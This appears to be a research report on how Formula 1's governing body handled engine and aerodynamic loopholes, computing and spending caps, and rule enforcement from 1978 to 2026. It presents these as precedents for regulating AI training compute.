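In the 2026 engine dispute, the temperature differed between the test and the track. In the October 2025 issue of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations* (2025), Article C5.4.3 barred any cylinder from having a "geometric compression ratio higher than 16.0" and required officials to check this with a procedure "executed at ambient temperature".

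The compression ratio is the volume inside a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume left when it is at the top. A higher ratio lets the engine get more work from the same fuel. A 2026 engine has six cylinders sharing 1,600 cc, so each piston sweeps about 267 cc between the bottom and top of its stroke. A ratio of 16:1 leaves 17.8 cc above the piston at the top, and 18:1 leaves 15.7 cc. For an engine to measure 16:1 cold and run at 18:1 hot, that space would have to shrink by about 2.1 cc per cylinder as the engine warmed up. Across the prescribed 80 mm bore, that is the same as the piston rising an extra 0.4 mm.

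Heat alone does not produce this effect. A steel connecting rod of the prescribed length, about 120 mm, grows by only about 0.16 mm between 20°C and 130°C, and the engine block around it also expands. A designer would have to choose materials and shapes so that the parts filling the combustion space expanded more than the parts enclosing it, or so that a small side cavity closed when hot. Motorsport.com's *F1 compression ratio saga* links the rivals' allegation to a pre-chamber, a small cavity connected to the cylinder. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), citing Italian press reports, describes a double combustion chamber in the Mercedes engine and something similar in Red Bull's. In principle, a 2 cc cavity would be enough if it were open during the cold test and closed in the race.

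Estimates of the gain vary widely:

- Toto Wolff, the head of the Mercedes team, put it at a few horsepower, according to Daily News' *Mercedes F1 engine controversy explained* (2026).
- Hughes, in *Advantage Mercedes?*, gave 10 to 15 horsepower and about 0.3 seconds a lap.
- The Race's *No hope for rivals until 2027* relied on one senior source, who valued the step from 16:1 to 18:1 at 10 kW, or 13 horsepower. The Race translated this into 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap, depending on the circuit.
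- GrandPrix247's *How Does Mercedes’ Formula 1 engine compression trick work?* reported 30 to 40 horsepower and a few tenths of a second.

The middle figures look the most plausible for a true compression ratio of 18:1. By the textbook formula, an ideal petrol engine is 2% to 3% more efficient at 18:1 than at 16:1. The rules cap the fuel at 3,000 MJ an hour, or 833 kW, so an engine that turned about half of that into power would gain roughly 10 kW. The claim of 30 to 40 horsepower is also inconsistent with the lap-time gain quoted alongside it, since by The Race's conversion that much power would be worth most of a second. Wolff's lower figure could also be right if the ratio in the hot engine rose by less than rivals believed.

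Wolff defended the engine's legality by saying that the FIA had known about the development all along and that the regulations were very clear on this. Ferrari, Audi and Honda objected in a letter to the FIA. According to Hughes, they relied on a general requirement that cars comply in all operating conditions. The FIA considered Mercedes' interpretation in effect legal, because it could not measure the ratio in a running engine and so had no evidence of a breach.

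GPblog's *Why the FIA has itself to blame for the 2026 engine loophole* argues that the FIA created the problem when it rewrote the rule. The earlier rule was a single sentence that capped the compression ratio at 18.0 and didn't mention temperature. The new wording helped Mercedes' case, but the FIA told PlanetF1 that its measuring procedure had not changed, so engines were also tested only cold under the old rule. The lower limit may have mattered more than the wording, because it gave manufacturers a reason to regain the compression they had lost.

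Fairly little of this is established beyond the cold test. Every engine that the FIA checked at the opening race in Australia complied. Rivals and the press alleged that Mercedes' compression ratio rose above 16:1 on the track and reached 18:1, but this remained unproven. PlanetF1's *Mid-season power unit fix would be anti-sport but could save F1 2026* said during the dispute that there was no proof and no admission, "just hearsay and finger pointing". The FIA's decision to add a hot test from June doesn't confirm the allegations, since a regulator may close a gap without knowing who has used it.

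### Toyota's hidden restrictor, 1995

Toyota's rally team also built a part that was legal whenever officials examined it, but this was fraud. Rally cars had to draw all their air through a restrictor, a ring that limits the engine's power by narrowing the turbocharger's intake. For 1995 the FIA cut the restrictor's diameter from 38 mm to 34 mm, according to *Season 1995*, a review of that year's World Rally Championship.

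Max Mosley, then the FIA's president, called Toyota's device the most ingenious he had seen in 30 years of motorsport. RallySport Magazine reproduces his explanation of how it worked. Three clips held a hose over the restrictor. When a mechanic tightened one clip with a special tool, the restrictor moved 5 mm outwards against a spring, and extra air reached the engine through the ring-shaped gap that opened behind it. An official had to undo the clips to inspect the restrictor, and the spring then returned it to its legal position.

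Goodwood's *The Toyota disqualified from the WRC* puts the gain at 25% more air and about 50 horsepower. The air figure is plausible, because a 38 mm opening has 25% more area than a 34 mm one. If it is right, Toyota had undone the effect of the FIA's cut from 38 mm to 34 mm.

Toyota's speed had already raised suspicion in Australia, where its cars ran side by side with the Subarus on a televised stage. In Spain that October, FIA officials impounded two turbochargers that the team had removed during the rally. Motor Sport's *Chaos reigns in Spain* reports that the officials found the restrictors could move and let air pass around them. The World Motor Sport Council took away all of Toyota's points for the year and banned the team for 12 months.

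Toyota's device worked much like the 1981 Brabham, which also returned to a legal position before anyone measured it. The two cases differed in the rules and in what officials knew. A car on springs has to move up and down, and officials had never held anyone to 60 mm at speed, whereas nothing required a restrictor to move and the rule allowed no air around it. Murray hid his valve, but by his account he told officials that the car ran below 60 mm. Toyota hid the breach itself and, once caught, did not defend the device as legal. *Benetton defense fails in rally world* (1995) quotes Toyota's motorsport chief, Ove Andersson, as conceding that "we have been up to no good". The team argued that its management had not known, and Mosley replied that the team was responsible anyway.

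### Ferrari's fuel flow, 2019

The Ferrari case of 2019 is harder to classify, because the FIA never established what the engine did. At the time, Formula 1 limited fuel flow to 100 kg an hour, and a meter in the fuel tank checked it about 2,000 times a second. Rivals wondered how Ferrari had become so fast on the straights. In October, Red Bull asked the FIA whether a team could use electrical pulses to exceed the limit between the meter's readings, according to Formula 1's *TECH TUESDAY* column.

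Suppose an engine drew fuel at 100 kg an hour at the instant of each reading but at 110 for half the time in between. The meter would record 100, while the true average would be 105. Even when the meter takes a reading every half a millisecond, a system timed to the readings can draw extra fuel between them.

Red Bull had outlined three methods, and the FIA replied in a technical directive that all three would be illegal. Autosport's *FIA reaches Ferrari "settlement" after 2019 F1 engine investigation* notes that Ferrari's advantage on the straights shrank around the time of this and later directives. This is weak evidence that Ferrari had broken the rules, because form also varies with the circuit and with rivals' upgrades. No team lodged a formal protest against Ferrari.

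The FIA investigated Ferrari's engine and announced a settlement on 28 February 2020. The FIA (2020) disclosed only that Ferrari would help it monitor engines better and assist with some research, and that the details would stay private. The seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines said they were "surprised and shocked". In a reply reproduced in *FIA responds to teams over Ferrari settlement objection*, the FIA said it had suspected that the engine did not always run within the limits. Ferrari insisted that it always did. The FIA was "not fully satisfied", but it did not think it could prove a breach unequivocally and wanted to avoid long litigation. It added a second fuel-flow sensor for 2020.

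Ferrari was neither convicted nor cleared, and the terms of its settlement with the FIA were secret, so outsiders could not judge whether the FIA had made a good deal. If the engine did exceed the fuel-flow limit between readings, that would have been a breach and not a loophole, because the rules prohibited any device whose "purpose and/or effect" was to increase the flow after the measuring point, whatever the meter recorded.

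Wolff said at the time that such a system would be "foul play", in Motorsport.com's *Breach of fuel-flow rule would be "foul play"*. In 2026, he defended an engine that rivals accused of exceeding a limit whenever nobody could measure it. The two positions are compatible under the wording of the rules, because Article C5.4.3, as it stood in October 2025, had no equivalent ban based on purpose or effect.

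## What happened when Formula 1 limited computing and spending?

For well over a decade, Formula 1 has limited the computing its teams use to design cars, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI rule based on training compute. The teams first agreed limits among themselves, the FIA wrote limits into its regulations for 2014, and a spending cap followed in 2021. Teams responded by getting more out of each unit the rules counted, and the chip maker AMD built at least one processor that suited the counting formula unusually well.

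### Why the teams accepted limits

Before a car reaches the track, engineers test its shape mainly in wind tunnels, where they blow air over a scale model, and with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), where a computer divides the space around the car into small cells and calculates how air moves through them. Spending more money improves both. By 2008 Renault had a cluster of 4,096 processor cores and BMW Sauber had one of 2,048, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Leads Formula 1 Supercomputer Championship*. Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* reported that in 2013 a typical team still ran its tunnel around the clock and completed more than 250 runs a week.

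If every team doubles its testing, costs rise but the finishing order may not change. Teams therefore had a reason to accept a limit if their rivals did too. The financial crisis of 2008, and Honda's withdrawal at the end of that year, made the savings urgent. According to ITPro's *How computing has revolutionised Formula 1*, the FIA's later limits were also meant to stop richer teams from gaining too large an advantage.

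Under a private pact called the resource restriction agreement, teams could run a wind tunnel for 60 hours a week or use 40 teraflops of computing. The pact depended on teams trusting each other's figures, and Ferrari and Red Bull left the teams' association at the end of 2011 amid a dispute over how to police it. The FIA's 2014 rules cut the limits to 30 hours or 30 teraflops and made them enforceable.

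### Counting operations

The FIA's *2016 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2016) set out how to count each simulation:

TotFLOPs = (MFPPC × CCF × NCU × NSS) / (604,800 × 8 × 1,000)

- MFPPC is the largest number of double-precision operations (high-precision arithmetic) that one core can perform in a clock cycle.
- CCF is the peak clock frequency in gigahertz, or billions of cycles a second.
- NCU is the number of cores the run used.
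- NSS is the number of seconds the run lasted.

The formula divides by the number of seconds in an eight-week testing period, and by 1,000 to convert billions of operations to trillions. The result is the average rate over the period, in teraflops. Since the period has a fixed length, a limit on the average also limits the total. The 2016 limit of 25 teraflops allowed about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in eight weeks, roughly a millionth of the training threshold in California's SB 53.

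Teams could trade computing for wind tunnel time. The limits were 25 teraflops of computing and 25 hours of tunnel time a week, but a team couldn't use both in full. If it used 15 teraflops, three-fifths of the computing limit, it could run its tunnel for only 10 hours a week, two-fifths of the tunnel limit.

The formula's weakness was its first term, which counted what a processor could do in theory. High Power Media's *CFD why Formula One is creating its own and less useful branch* criticized the definition as fuzzy on "theoretical peak". A processor's arithmetic units often sit idle while a CFD program waits for data from memory, but the formula still counted that idle capacity toward the team's limit.

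The FIA had already made one exception, for some Intel processors with a feature called AVX, which let each core perform eight operations per cycle instead of four. A team that could prove to the auditor that it did not use AVX could count those cores at four operations per cycle.

Suppose a team runs a simulation on 1,000 cores at 2.5 GHz for ten hours. The table shows how many such runs would fit into one testing period if the team used no wind tunnel. The last column uses the formula the FIA introduced for 2018.

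| Operations per cycle per core | Teraflops counted for one run | Runs within the old limit of 25 teraflops | Runs within the 2018 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.149 | 168 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 336 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 672 | 400 |

Under the old formula, a team could run four times as many simulations by choosing cores with a quarter of the rated arithmetic capacity. Each simulation might run only slightly slower if it spent most of its time waiting for data from memory.

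### AMD's "Fangio" processor

AMD made such a processor, a version of its Opteron 6276 server chip with reduced floating-point capability. In a case study published by AMD, Simon Williams, who ran aerodynamic software development at Mercedes, recalls that around 2012 AMD created a custom chip called Fangio "which was pushing the boundaries of the regulations". AMD uses its case studies to sell processors, but it is a good source for the existence of its own chip, and Williams's team had no obvious reason to invent the story.

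Saw (2022), in *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win*, writes that AMD built the chip for Ferrari and capped it at two operations per cycle on each core, which let Ferrari do up to four times as much CFD work as its rivals. Ferrari is a plausible customer, since AMD had sponsored the team for years, but Saw's article is this report's only source for the customer and the size of the gain. By arithmetic, the gain is at most fourfold, compared with a processor rated at eight operations per cycle, and only double compared with an Intel chip with AVX turned off. Both figures describe the core-hours available, and a core that does fewer operations per cycle would finish some parts of a simulation more slowly.

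If Saw is right about the purpose, Fangio was a loophole in the same sense as the double diffuser. The processor did perform few operations per cycle, so the count was accurate, but the team could simulate more than the limit was meant to allow. The team had some defence, because a formula that counts idle capacity overstates how much computing has been done. It was still odd that a rule intended partly to save money led a team to commission a special chip.

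### From operations to allocation units

The FIA's *2018 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017) introduced a new formula that left out operations per cycle:

AUh = (NCU × NSS × CCF) / 3,600

AUh stands for allocation unit hours, and the other terms mean the same as before. The ten-hour run above uses 1,000 × 36,000 × 2.5 / 3,600, or 25,000 units, regardless of the processor's rated arithmetic. A team that used no wind tunnel was limited to 10 million units (10 MAUh) per period. The FIA describes one unit as equivalent to an hour on one core, but under its formula that is true only at 1 GHz.

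Teams could keep using the old formula only for computers they had nominated by 1 January 2017. The new formula allowed more running on processors rated above about 3.4 operations per cycle, which included most ordinary ones, but less on slower designs such as a core rated at two. Another new clause required any hardware in use after 1 January 2018 to be available to all competitors on a non-exclusive basis, so a team could no longer keep a custom processor to itself.

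The regulations give no reason for the changes. The changes would have stopped another Fangio, but the FIA may just have wanted a count that was easier to audit as processors became more complicated.

Because the new formula counted processor cycles, teams now had an incentive to get as much work as possible out of each one. Mercedes switched to AMD's EPYC processors in 2020, and Williams explained in Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices* that the aim was to maximise the work done "per clock cycle". The team reported a 20% improvement, compared with the usual one or two per cent from a new generation of chips. AMD also says the change halved the time for design iterations. A 20% faster computer shortens a run by only about a sixth, so that claim makes sense only if the time saved let engineers fit in a second run overnight.

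Mercedes had bought a better product that its rivals could also buy, which the rules allowed. But the total amount of simulation rose without any increase in the count. The FIA says it periodically revises the CFD limits to account for such advances.

### The present limits

Since 2021, teams have not been able to trade wind-tunnel time for computing. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Operational Regulations* (2026) set separate limits on the two for each of the year's six testing periods. The base allowance per period is 320 wind-tunnel runs, 80 hours with the wind on, 400 hours of tunnel occupancy, 6 MAUh of computing and 2,000 new car shapes for simulation.

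A team's allowance then depends on its position in the constructors' championship. The leading team gets 70% of the base, each place below adds five percentage points, and teams in tenth or lower get 115%. The FIA uses the previous year's final order for the first three periods and the current order for the rest. The champions therefore start the year with 4.2 MAUh and 1,400 new shapes, and the team in tenth starts with 6.9 MAUh and 2,300 shapes. The last team now gets 64% more than the first, up from 25% more in 2021.

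Limiting the number of shapes as well as the amount of computing makes it harder for a team to gain from a better processor. A team that used all 2,000 shapes would have an average of 3,000 units per shape, enough to run 1,000 cores at 2.5 GHz for 72 minutes. A more efficient computer would let it study each shape in more detail, but it still could not try more than 2,000.

Limiting the number of shapes also gave teams a reason to fit several experiments into one shape, and much of the rulebook's detail exists to prevent this. The bodywork must be symmetrical, with small exceptions, so a team cannot test one design on the left of the car and another on the right. A simulation of two cars counts as two shapes. Teams may not use the settings at the edge of a simulation to imitate a part that isn't there.

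Two rules cover hardware. Teams must count a processor at no less than its standard clock speed, which the FIA says prevents "deliberate underclocking". They must also run the main calculation on ordinary central processors (CPUs), although the FIA plans to allow graphics processors (GPUs) from 2028. Otmar Szafnauer of Force India told The Next Platform that he hoped the FIA would one day lift the computing cap, partly for the sake of CFD as a science. The CPU rule is a clear example of the drawback he had in mind, because it kept teams from using a type of chip that engineers elsewhere could use.

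The rules now also mention AI, classing machine learning based on simulation results as part of a simulation's "post processing", which makes it a restricted activity. But the 6 MAUh limit covers only the solver, the stage that calculates the airflow. On the wording alone, a team could apparently use unlimited computing to train a model on simulations it had already run, then use the model to choose which shapes to simulate next. The FIA's unpublished guidance to teams may deal with this.

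Teams report their usage within 14 days of the end of each period and must keep the digital surface of every simulated car for at least two years, unless the FIA lets them delete it sooner. The FIA also arranges independent inspections. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowance, so a team that made 325 tunnel runs against a limit of 320 would get 270 next time. These rules seem to have made teams careful. Force India tracked its operations and blocked new simulations as it neared the limit, according to Digital Engineering (2017).

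### The cost cap

Limits on testing left teams free to spend on everything else. From 2021 the FIA capped each team's total spending on performance, at $145 million that year, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023, before adjustments for inflation and extra races. The cap covers most of the cost of designing, building and running the cars, including the computers used for CFD. It has excluded marketing and the pay of the drivers and the three other highest earners, among other things. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) have separate articles on which companies' costs count, which costs teams may exclude and how they must adjust the rest.

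Spending is harder to measure than clock cycles because someone has to decide what each payment was for. For example, Red Bull believed it was about £3.7 million under the cap in 2021, the cap's first year. The FIA found that the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million of costs, including catering, employers' social security contributions and unused parts, and was therefore £1.86 million (1.6%) over. The FIA also accepted that the excess would have been £0.43 million (0.37%) if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, and it found no evidence of bad faith.

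In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for 12 months for overspending. According to GrandPrix247, an overspend below 5% counts as minor, while a larger one brings a compulsory loss of championship points. Max Verstappen kept the 2021 drivers' title, which he had won for the team ten months before the FIA settled the case.

The cut in testing probably hurt Red Bull more than the fine, which the team could afford. As champions, Red Bull had only 70% of the base testing allowance for early 2023, and the penalty reduced this to 63%. The team still won 21 of that season's 22 races. But the engineers had done much of the work on the 2023 car before the penalty took effect, so the wins don't prove that it was useless.

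Later reviews have found no comparable overspend. For the 2024 season, nine of the ten teams and all five engine manufacturers complied, and Aston Martin committed a minor procedural breach, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm findings from 2024 Cost Cap review*. Aston Martin stayed within the cap but submitted unaudited accounts by the 31 March 2025 deadline because its audited accounts were late, according to RACER's *FIA confirms nine teams in compliance with F1 cost cap* (2025). The review took about seven months, and F1i's *FIA clears all F1 teams on 2024 cost cap* says the wait added to rumours that a leading team had overspent and was disputing the findings.

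### Sister companies and moving staff

Several teams belong to groups that also sell engineering services or design road cars and boats. Such a group could pay engineers to solve a problem in a project outside the cap and then bring the solution, or the engineers, into the racing team. The accounts might correctly record the work as boat design even though the racing team also benefited from it. Early in 2023 the FIA responded with a directive, TD45, clarifying that teams could not use intellectual property from these other businesses in Formula 1 without counting its cost toward the cap.

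The same problem had arisen earlier with the testing limits. In 2016 they applied to a team, its related companies and its contractors, but a company planning to enter Formula 1 did not have to report its testing until it officially became a competitor. RACER reported that Mercedes asked the stewards in Abu Dhabi in November 2015 to clarify what it called ambiguities in these rules. People in the sport generally took the question to be about Ferrari's work with Haas, which was preparing to enter the following year. By 2018 the rules also covered any outside body that did aerodynamic work "for its own purposes" and later gave a team the results.

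That wording covers data better than what engineers know. An engineer who changes jobs can leave every file behind and still remember which ideas failed. The February edition of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Operational Regulations* (2026) had an article on the "Movement of Personnel" among its testing restrictions, but by June the article was no longer in that chapter. The FIA can hardly forbid engineers to change employers, so this gap will probably remain partly open.

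### How the caps changed the teams

The caps did reduce the inputs they covered. A team's base allowance of wind-on time, when air is moving through the wind tunnel, has fallen from as much as 60 hours a week under the private agreement to about ten, and its tunnel runs have fallen from more than 250 a week to about 40. Teams also became more selective about upgrades. Autosport observed in 2022 that they were planning when to introduce new parts instead of fitting every improvement they found.

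Teams could also shift work to a more useful time, because a limit for each period cannot stop a rich team from using its allowance on a future car years in advance. The FIA therefore banned all wind-tunnel and CFD work on 2026 cars until 1 January 2025 (Cooper, 2023, *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing*). It had imposed a similar ban before the 2022 rules.

It is harder to judge whether the caps made the racing more equal. McLaren finished fourth in 2023, began the next year with 85% of the base allowance against Red Bull's 70%, and won the 2024 constructors' championship. The sliding scale was meant to make this possible, but McLaren had also started using a new wind tunnel and reorganised its engineering staff. Red Bull's record in 2023 suggests that the scale has a limited effect, since a team with good ideas can win with the smallest allowance on the grid, and limits on computing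 or spending do not measure the quality of those ideas.

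## How quickly did racing regulators respond, and by what means?

Racing regulators took between six days and about six years to deal with the eight devices in the table below, and dealt with six within a year. Their speed depended largely on what they had to do to stop a device. A governing body that could act alone sometimes needed only days, whereas one that had to rewrite a rule usually waited for the next season.

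| Device | First raced | First official ruling | End of use or advantage | Interval | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brabham fan car | 17 June 1978 | Stewards allowed it at the same meeting | 23 June 1978 | 6 days | Ban by the governing body |
| Brabham sinking suspension | 15 March 1981 | Officials accepted it in Argentina, April 1981 | May 1981 | About 11 weeks | Permission for every team to lower its cars |
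| Penske's pushrod engine | 29 May 1994 | USAC let it race, May 1994 | 29 May 1994 | One race | Lower turbocharger pressure for later races |
| Renault mass damper | September 2005 | Stewards allowed it, 28 July 2006 | 22 August 2006 | About 11 months | Appeal court judgment |
| Double diffuser | 29 March 2009 | Stewards allowed it, 26 March 2009 | 14 November 2010 | Nearly 20 months | New rules for 2011 |
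| AMD's Fangio processor | Around 2012, in private | None known | 2018 | About 6 years | New counting formula |
| Mercedes dual-axis steering | 5 July 2020 | Stewards allowed it, 3 July 2020 | 13 December 2020 | About 5 months | New rules for 2021 |
| Mercedes engine (alleged) | 8 March 2026 | FIA treated it as legal before the season | 1 June 2026 at the earliest | About 12 weeks | Hot test and a new clause |

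Each interval runs from the device's first race to the date it became illegal or lost its advantage. If a ban began with a new season, the interval ends at the last race of the old one. A different starting point would change some of the figures. Mercedes showed its dual-axis steering at a test in February 2020, nearly ten months before the system's last race, but the pandemic delayed the start of the season until July. Counting races instead of time would widen the differences, since the double diffuser was legal for 36 Grands Prix and the 2026 engine raced in only five before the hot test.

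The Fangio row is the least certain. The start date comes from one engineer's recollection, and nobody has shown that the FIA changed its formula because of the chip.

The table lists famous cases rather than a random sample, so it can't give an average response time. People remember the devices that won races or caused disputes. A full list would also include parts that the FIA rejected in private before they raced, with a response time of zero, and devices that no outsider has noticed, some of which may have stayed in use for years.

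### The hot test of 2026

Audi, Honda and Ferrari wanted the FIA to act on the Mercedes engine before the season began in Australia, according to *Mercedes faces F1 engine loophole ban for Monaco GP*, a preview on the racing site Crash.net. The rule on compression ratio required measurement at ambient temperature, so the FIA had to change the text rather than just tell its inspectors to heat the engines. It also needed a method for measuring a hot engine.

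The FIA and the engine manufacturers worked together for weeks or months on that method to quantify how much the ratio changes between ambient and operating temperature. Once they had validated it, the FIA asked the manufacturers to vote electronically on a proposal that would require engines to meet the 16:1 limit at both ambient temperature and 130°C from 1 August 2026.

The August plan did not last. Noble explains in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* that it gave the other manufacturers little room to exploit the compression ratio themselves, so the talks continued. On 28 February the FIA announced what it called a compromise, under which officials would measure the ratio both hot and cold from 1 June 2026, and only hot from 2027. The World Motor Sport Council approved the amendments unanimously, and the manufacturers were unanimous on the parts they voted on.

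With the earlier date, the hot test covered six more races. War in Iran then prevented two races from taking place in April as planned, so Mercedes had five races before the change instead of seven.

Dropping the cold test for 2027 relaxes the rule for most manufacturers. Noble points out that an engine's compression ratio typically falls as it warms up. Suppose it falls by 0.3. While both tests apply, a manufacturer can build the engine to a ratio of 16.0 when cold, and it will run at 15.7 when hot. Under the hot test alone, the manufacturer can build it to 16.3 cold and run it at 16.0. An engine whose ratio rises with heat gains nothing from the change, because the hot test already limits it. The rivals therefore got an earlier test and, from 2027, a chance to recover some compression.

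The FIA also added a clause for the rest of 2026. The clause, which Noble quotes, prohibits any part or combination of parts that is meant to push a running engine's ratio above 16.0, or that has this effect. A manufacturer would therefore still break the rule if its engine passed at exactly 130°C but exceeded 16:1 at some other temperature.

Mercedes did not vote against any of this. Its team principal, Toto Wolff, had first said that a change would "screw" the company, according to Crash.net's *FIA makes final ruling on Mercedes F1 engine controversy*. He later called the affair a storm in a teacup, saying that the change made no difference to Mercedes and that it wanted to be a good citizen of the sport. He may have meant it, but Phillips reports in *Is the F1 compression ratio issue continuing a decade-long habit?* that Wolff also expected a "super majority" of rivals and the FIA to push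 the change through. Mercedes would then have had little reason to cast the only vote against it.

### What happened to Mercedes after 1 June

Mercedes won less often after the hot test began, but most of the decline came months later and had other possible causes.

| | 5 races before 1 June | 18 races after |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by the Mercedes team | 5 | 8 |
| Wins by other teams with Mercedes engines | 0 | 3 |
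| Wins with Ferrari or Red Bull engines | 0 | 7 |
| Pole positions with Mercedes engines | 5 | 13 |
| Average growth in Mercedes' lead over Ferrari, points per race weekend | 14.4 | 6.6 |

Mercedes still won both championships. According to RacingNews365, the team led Ferrari by 72 points before the Monaco Grand Prix, the first race under the new test. It finished the season 191 points ahead.

Mercedes won in Monaco, but the result was weak evidence of the hot test's effect because engine power matters less there than at any other circuit. A week later in Barcelona, Mercedes lost a Grand Prix for the first time that year. The former team manager Peter Windsor wondered whether the hot test had reduced its engine's power, because George Russell had failed to pull away while leading, GPFans reported. Windsor added that he would need to see more races, and Russell won the next one.

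Qualifying results are probably a better guide to engine power than race wins, because strategy and breakdowns affect them less. Cars with Mercedes engines took pole position at all ten races from Monaco to Azerbaijan in late September. If the test had removed a large advantage in June, a car with a rival engine would probably have taken at least one of those poles. Red Bull, with its own engine, then won five of the last eight races, which looks more like the result of development during the season than of the test.

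The FIA's own engine rankings are also evidence against a large loss. Under a new system called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO), the FIA compares the manufacturers' combustion engines and allows extra upgrades to any engine at least 2% behind the best. Waterworth (2026), in *Mercedes, Ferrari poised for surprise F1 engine free-kick*, reports that the first ranking followed the opening five rounds, all before the hot test, and put Red Bull's engine first. Mercedes was 2% to 4% behind, and Ferrari, Audi and Honda were more than 4% behind, according to *FIA grants no new engine concessions after second review* (2026) on Grandprix.com.

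A second ranking, covering the season up to the Hungarian Grand Prix in July, gave nobody any further upgrades. The middle estimate of what the alleged trick was worth is 10 kW, or 2.5% of the roughly 400 kW the combustion engines produce. If the ranking tracks power, losing that much would have pushed Mercedes's deficit past 4% and presumably earned it a second upgrade.

That inference fails if Red Bull lost power too, and the press has suggested that its engine used a similar design. Red Bull also disputed the first ranking. Its team principal, Laurent Mekies, said in *Red Bull explains FIA engine review* (Motorsport.com, 2026) that no "single data sample" showed Red Bull had a better combustion engine than Mercedes. Both companies had an interest in the ranking, because the manufacturer with the best engine gets no extra upgrades.

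There is no public evidence that Mercedes had to change its engine for 1 June. It had said all along that the engine would pass. F1VILÁG's *Mercedes* (2026) reported that the team fitted fresh engines in Austria at the end of June, which gave slightly more performance, but had not yet used its ADUO upgrade. The upgraded version was due at Monza in September.

The hot test may also have been less strict than it sounded. In November F1VILÁG, relying on Italian press reports, wrote that officials heated the oil to 130°C but waited for the cylinder head to cool before measuring, because they had no instrument they could use on a hot engine without risking burns. It also reported that a tolerance allowed readings of up to 16.7:1 and that no engine gave an irregular result. These details are unofficial, but if they are correct, the FIA had partly recreated the cold test, and the tolerance alone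 covered more than a third of the change in volume needed to go from 16:1 to 18:1.

According to the same article, a sensor in the combustion chamber will measure the ratio in real time from 2027, and Mercedes and Red Bull will then have to give up their designs. Gazzetta's *Η FIA βάζει τέλος στα «τρικ» των κινητήρων Mercedes και Red Bull* also predicts that the 2027 rules will force both companies to redesign, although it may rely on the same Italian reports. If this account is right, the FIA accepted the designs as legal for all of 2026, and the table's end date should be December, not June.

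### The FIA's instruments

A technical directive is usually the FIA's fastest tool because it doesn't need a vote. The FIA used its 2019 directive on fuel flow to warn every team at once, without having to show that anyone had broken the rule. But a directive is only the FIA's opinion. In 2006 the FIA's own stewards rejected its view of mass dampers, and the FIA prevailed only on appeal.

A new test keeps the limit the same and changes how officials check it. For bodywork, the FIA has long reserved the right to introduce further load tests on any part that seems to move while the car is running. This power let it tighten the test on rear-wing gaps within a week in March 2025. The engine rules gave it no comparable power over the compression test, so it could change that test only by amending the article.

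The FIA doesn't always act that quickly. In January 2025, it told teams that a stricter front-wing test would begin on 1 June, and they had to design stiffer wings in the meantime (RNZ, 2025). That notice period of about five months was roughly as long as the dual-axis steering lasted.

Regulators can't close a loophole by inspecting cars, because inspection only enforces the existing rules. *FIA confirms Lewis Hamilton findings after further Ferrari inspection* (Harden, 2026) reports that the FIA carried out what it called an "extensive physical inspection" of Hamilton's Ferrari after he won in Barcelona in June 2026. Hamilton kept the win. Such checks deter hidden breaches like Toyota's in 1995, but a more thorough inspection of the double diffuser would have revealed nothing new.

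Rule changes made on safety grounds need approval from the World Motor Sport Council but not from the teams. This lets the FIA overrule teams that a change would disadvantage, which is sensible when drivers might get hurt. In 2022, for example, the new cars bounced so violently on the straights that drivers complained of pain, and the FIA limited the bouncing mid-season. But almost any device that makes a car faster also makes it more dangerous in some sense, so a governing body could cite safety to avoid a vote it expected to lose, and the teams would find it hard to prove that this was the motive.

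Bans that take effect the next season go through the ordinary procedure. The World Motor Sport Council ratified changes for both 2027 and 2028 at its June 2026 meeting (Formula 1, *FIA’s WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028*, 2026). In July the Greek site Gazzetta reported that the FIA was closing further loopholes in the 2027 rules after studying data from the teams' upgrades (*H FIA αλλάζει τους κανονισμούς του 2027 και «κλείνει παράθυρα»*). The season's end is a natural deadline because teams design largely new cars each winter anyway. How long a device stays in use therefore depends on when it appears, and one that appears at the first race can last the whole season.

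In a negotiated withdrawal, the team gives up the device without a ruling against it. By a widely repeated account, the other teams pressed Bernie Ecclestone, who owned Brabham and also led the constructors' association, to withdraw the fan car in 1978. He agreed to withdraw it after three more races, but the governing body banned fans before the next race. In early 2006 the FIA asked three teams to change their rear wings. Such a request is quick and avoids litigation, but other teams don't learn exactly where the limit lies. The secret settlement with Ferrari in 2020 had the same drawback on a larger scale.

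### How rivals expose a design

Rivals often find a new device before the regulator does. They study photographs, onboard footage and each other's speed on the straights, and hire each other's engineers. A team that suspects something can lodge a protest, which forces the stewards to rule in public, or ask the FIA privately whether a similar device would be legal. Asking privately is easier and less risky, since the team doesn't have to accuse anyone and may be allowed to copy the idea if the FIA says yes.

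These methods led to very early decisions on three of the devices in the table. Rivals protested against the fan car at its first race. Red Bull challenged Mercedes' steering on the first day of practice for the 2020 season. Complaints about the 2026 engine began in the winter, and the FIA announced the new test before the first race. By contrast, no team seems to have protested about the Fangio processor, which ran in a computer room where rivals couldn't photograph it.

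Rivals are useful informants, but they choose their complaints to suit themselves. Phillips argues that Audi, Honda and Ferrari had not found the same trick and saw a chance to bring Mercedes down. Red Bull's engine chief, Ben Hodgkinson, dismissed the affair in January as "a lot of noise about nothing", and Mekies later said the team didn't mind which way the rules went. This would make sense if Red Bull had a similar design, although nobody has proved that it did. If every manufacturer had found the trick, perhaps none would have complained, and the 16:1 limit would have lost its effect.

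### The case for waiting

Formula 1's rules list innovation among the sport's objectives, and a team that reads the rules better than its rivals has arguably earned some benefit. An immediate ban removes that benefit after the team has already paid to develop the idea. If the FIA always acted within a week, teams would put less effort into finding gaps, as the rule makers want, but they might also take fewer risks on plainly legal ideas.

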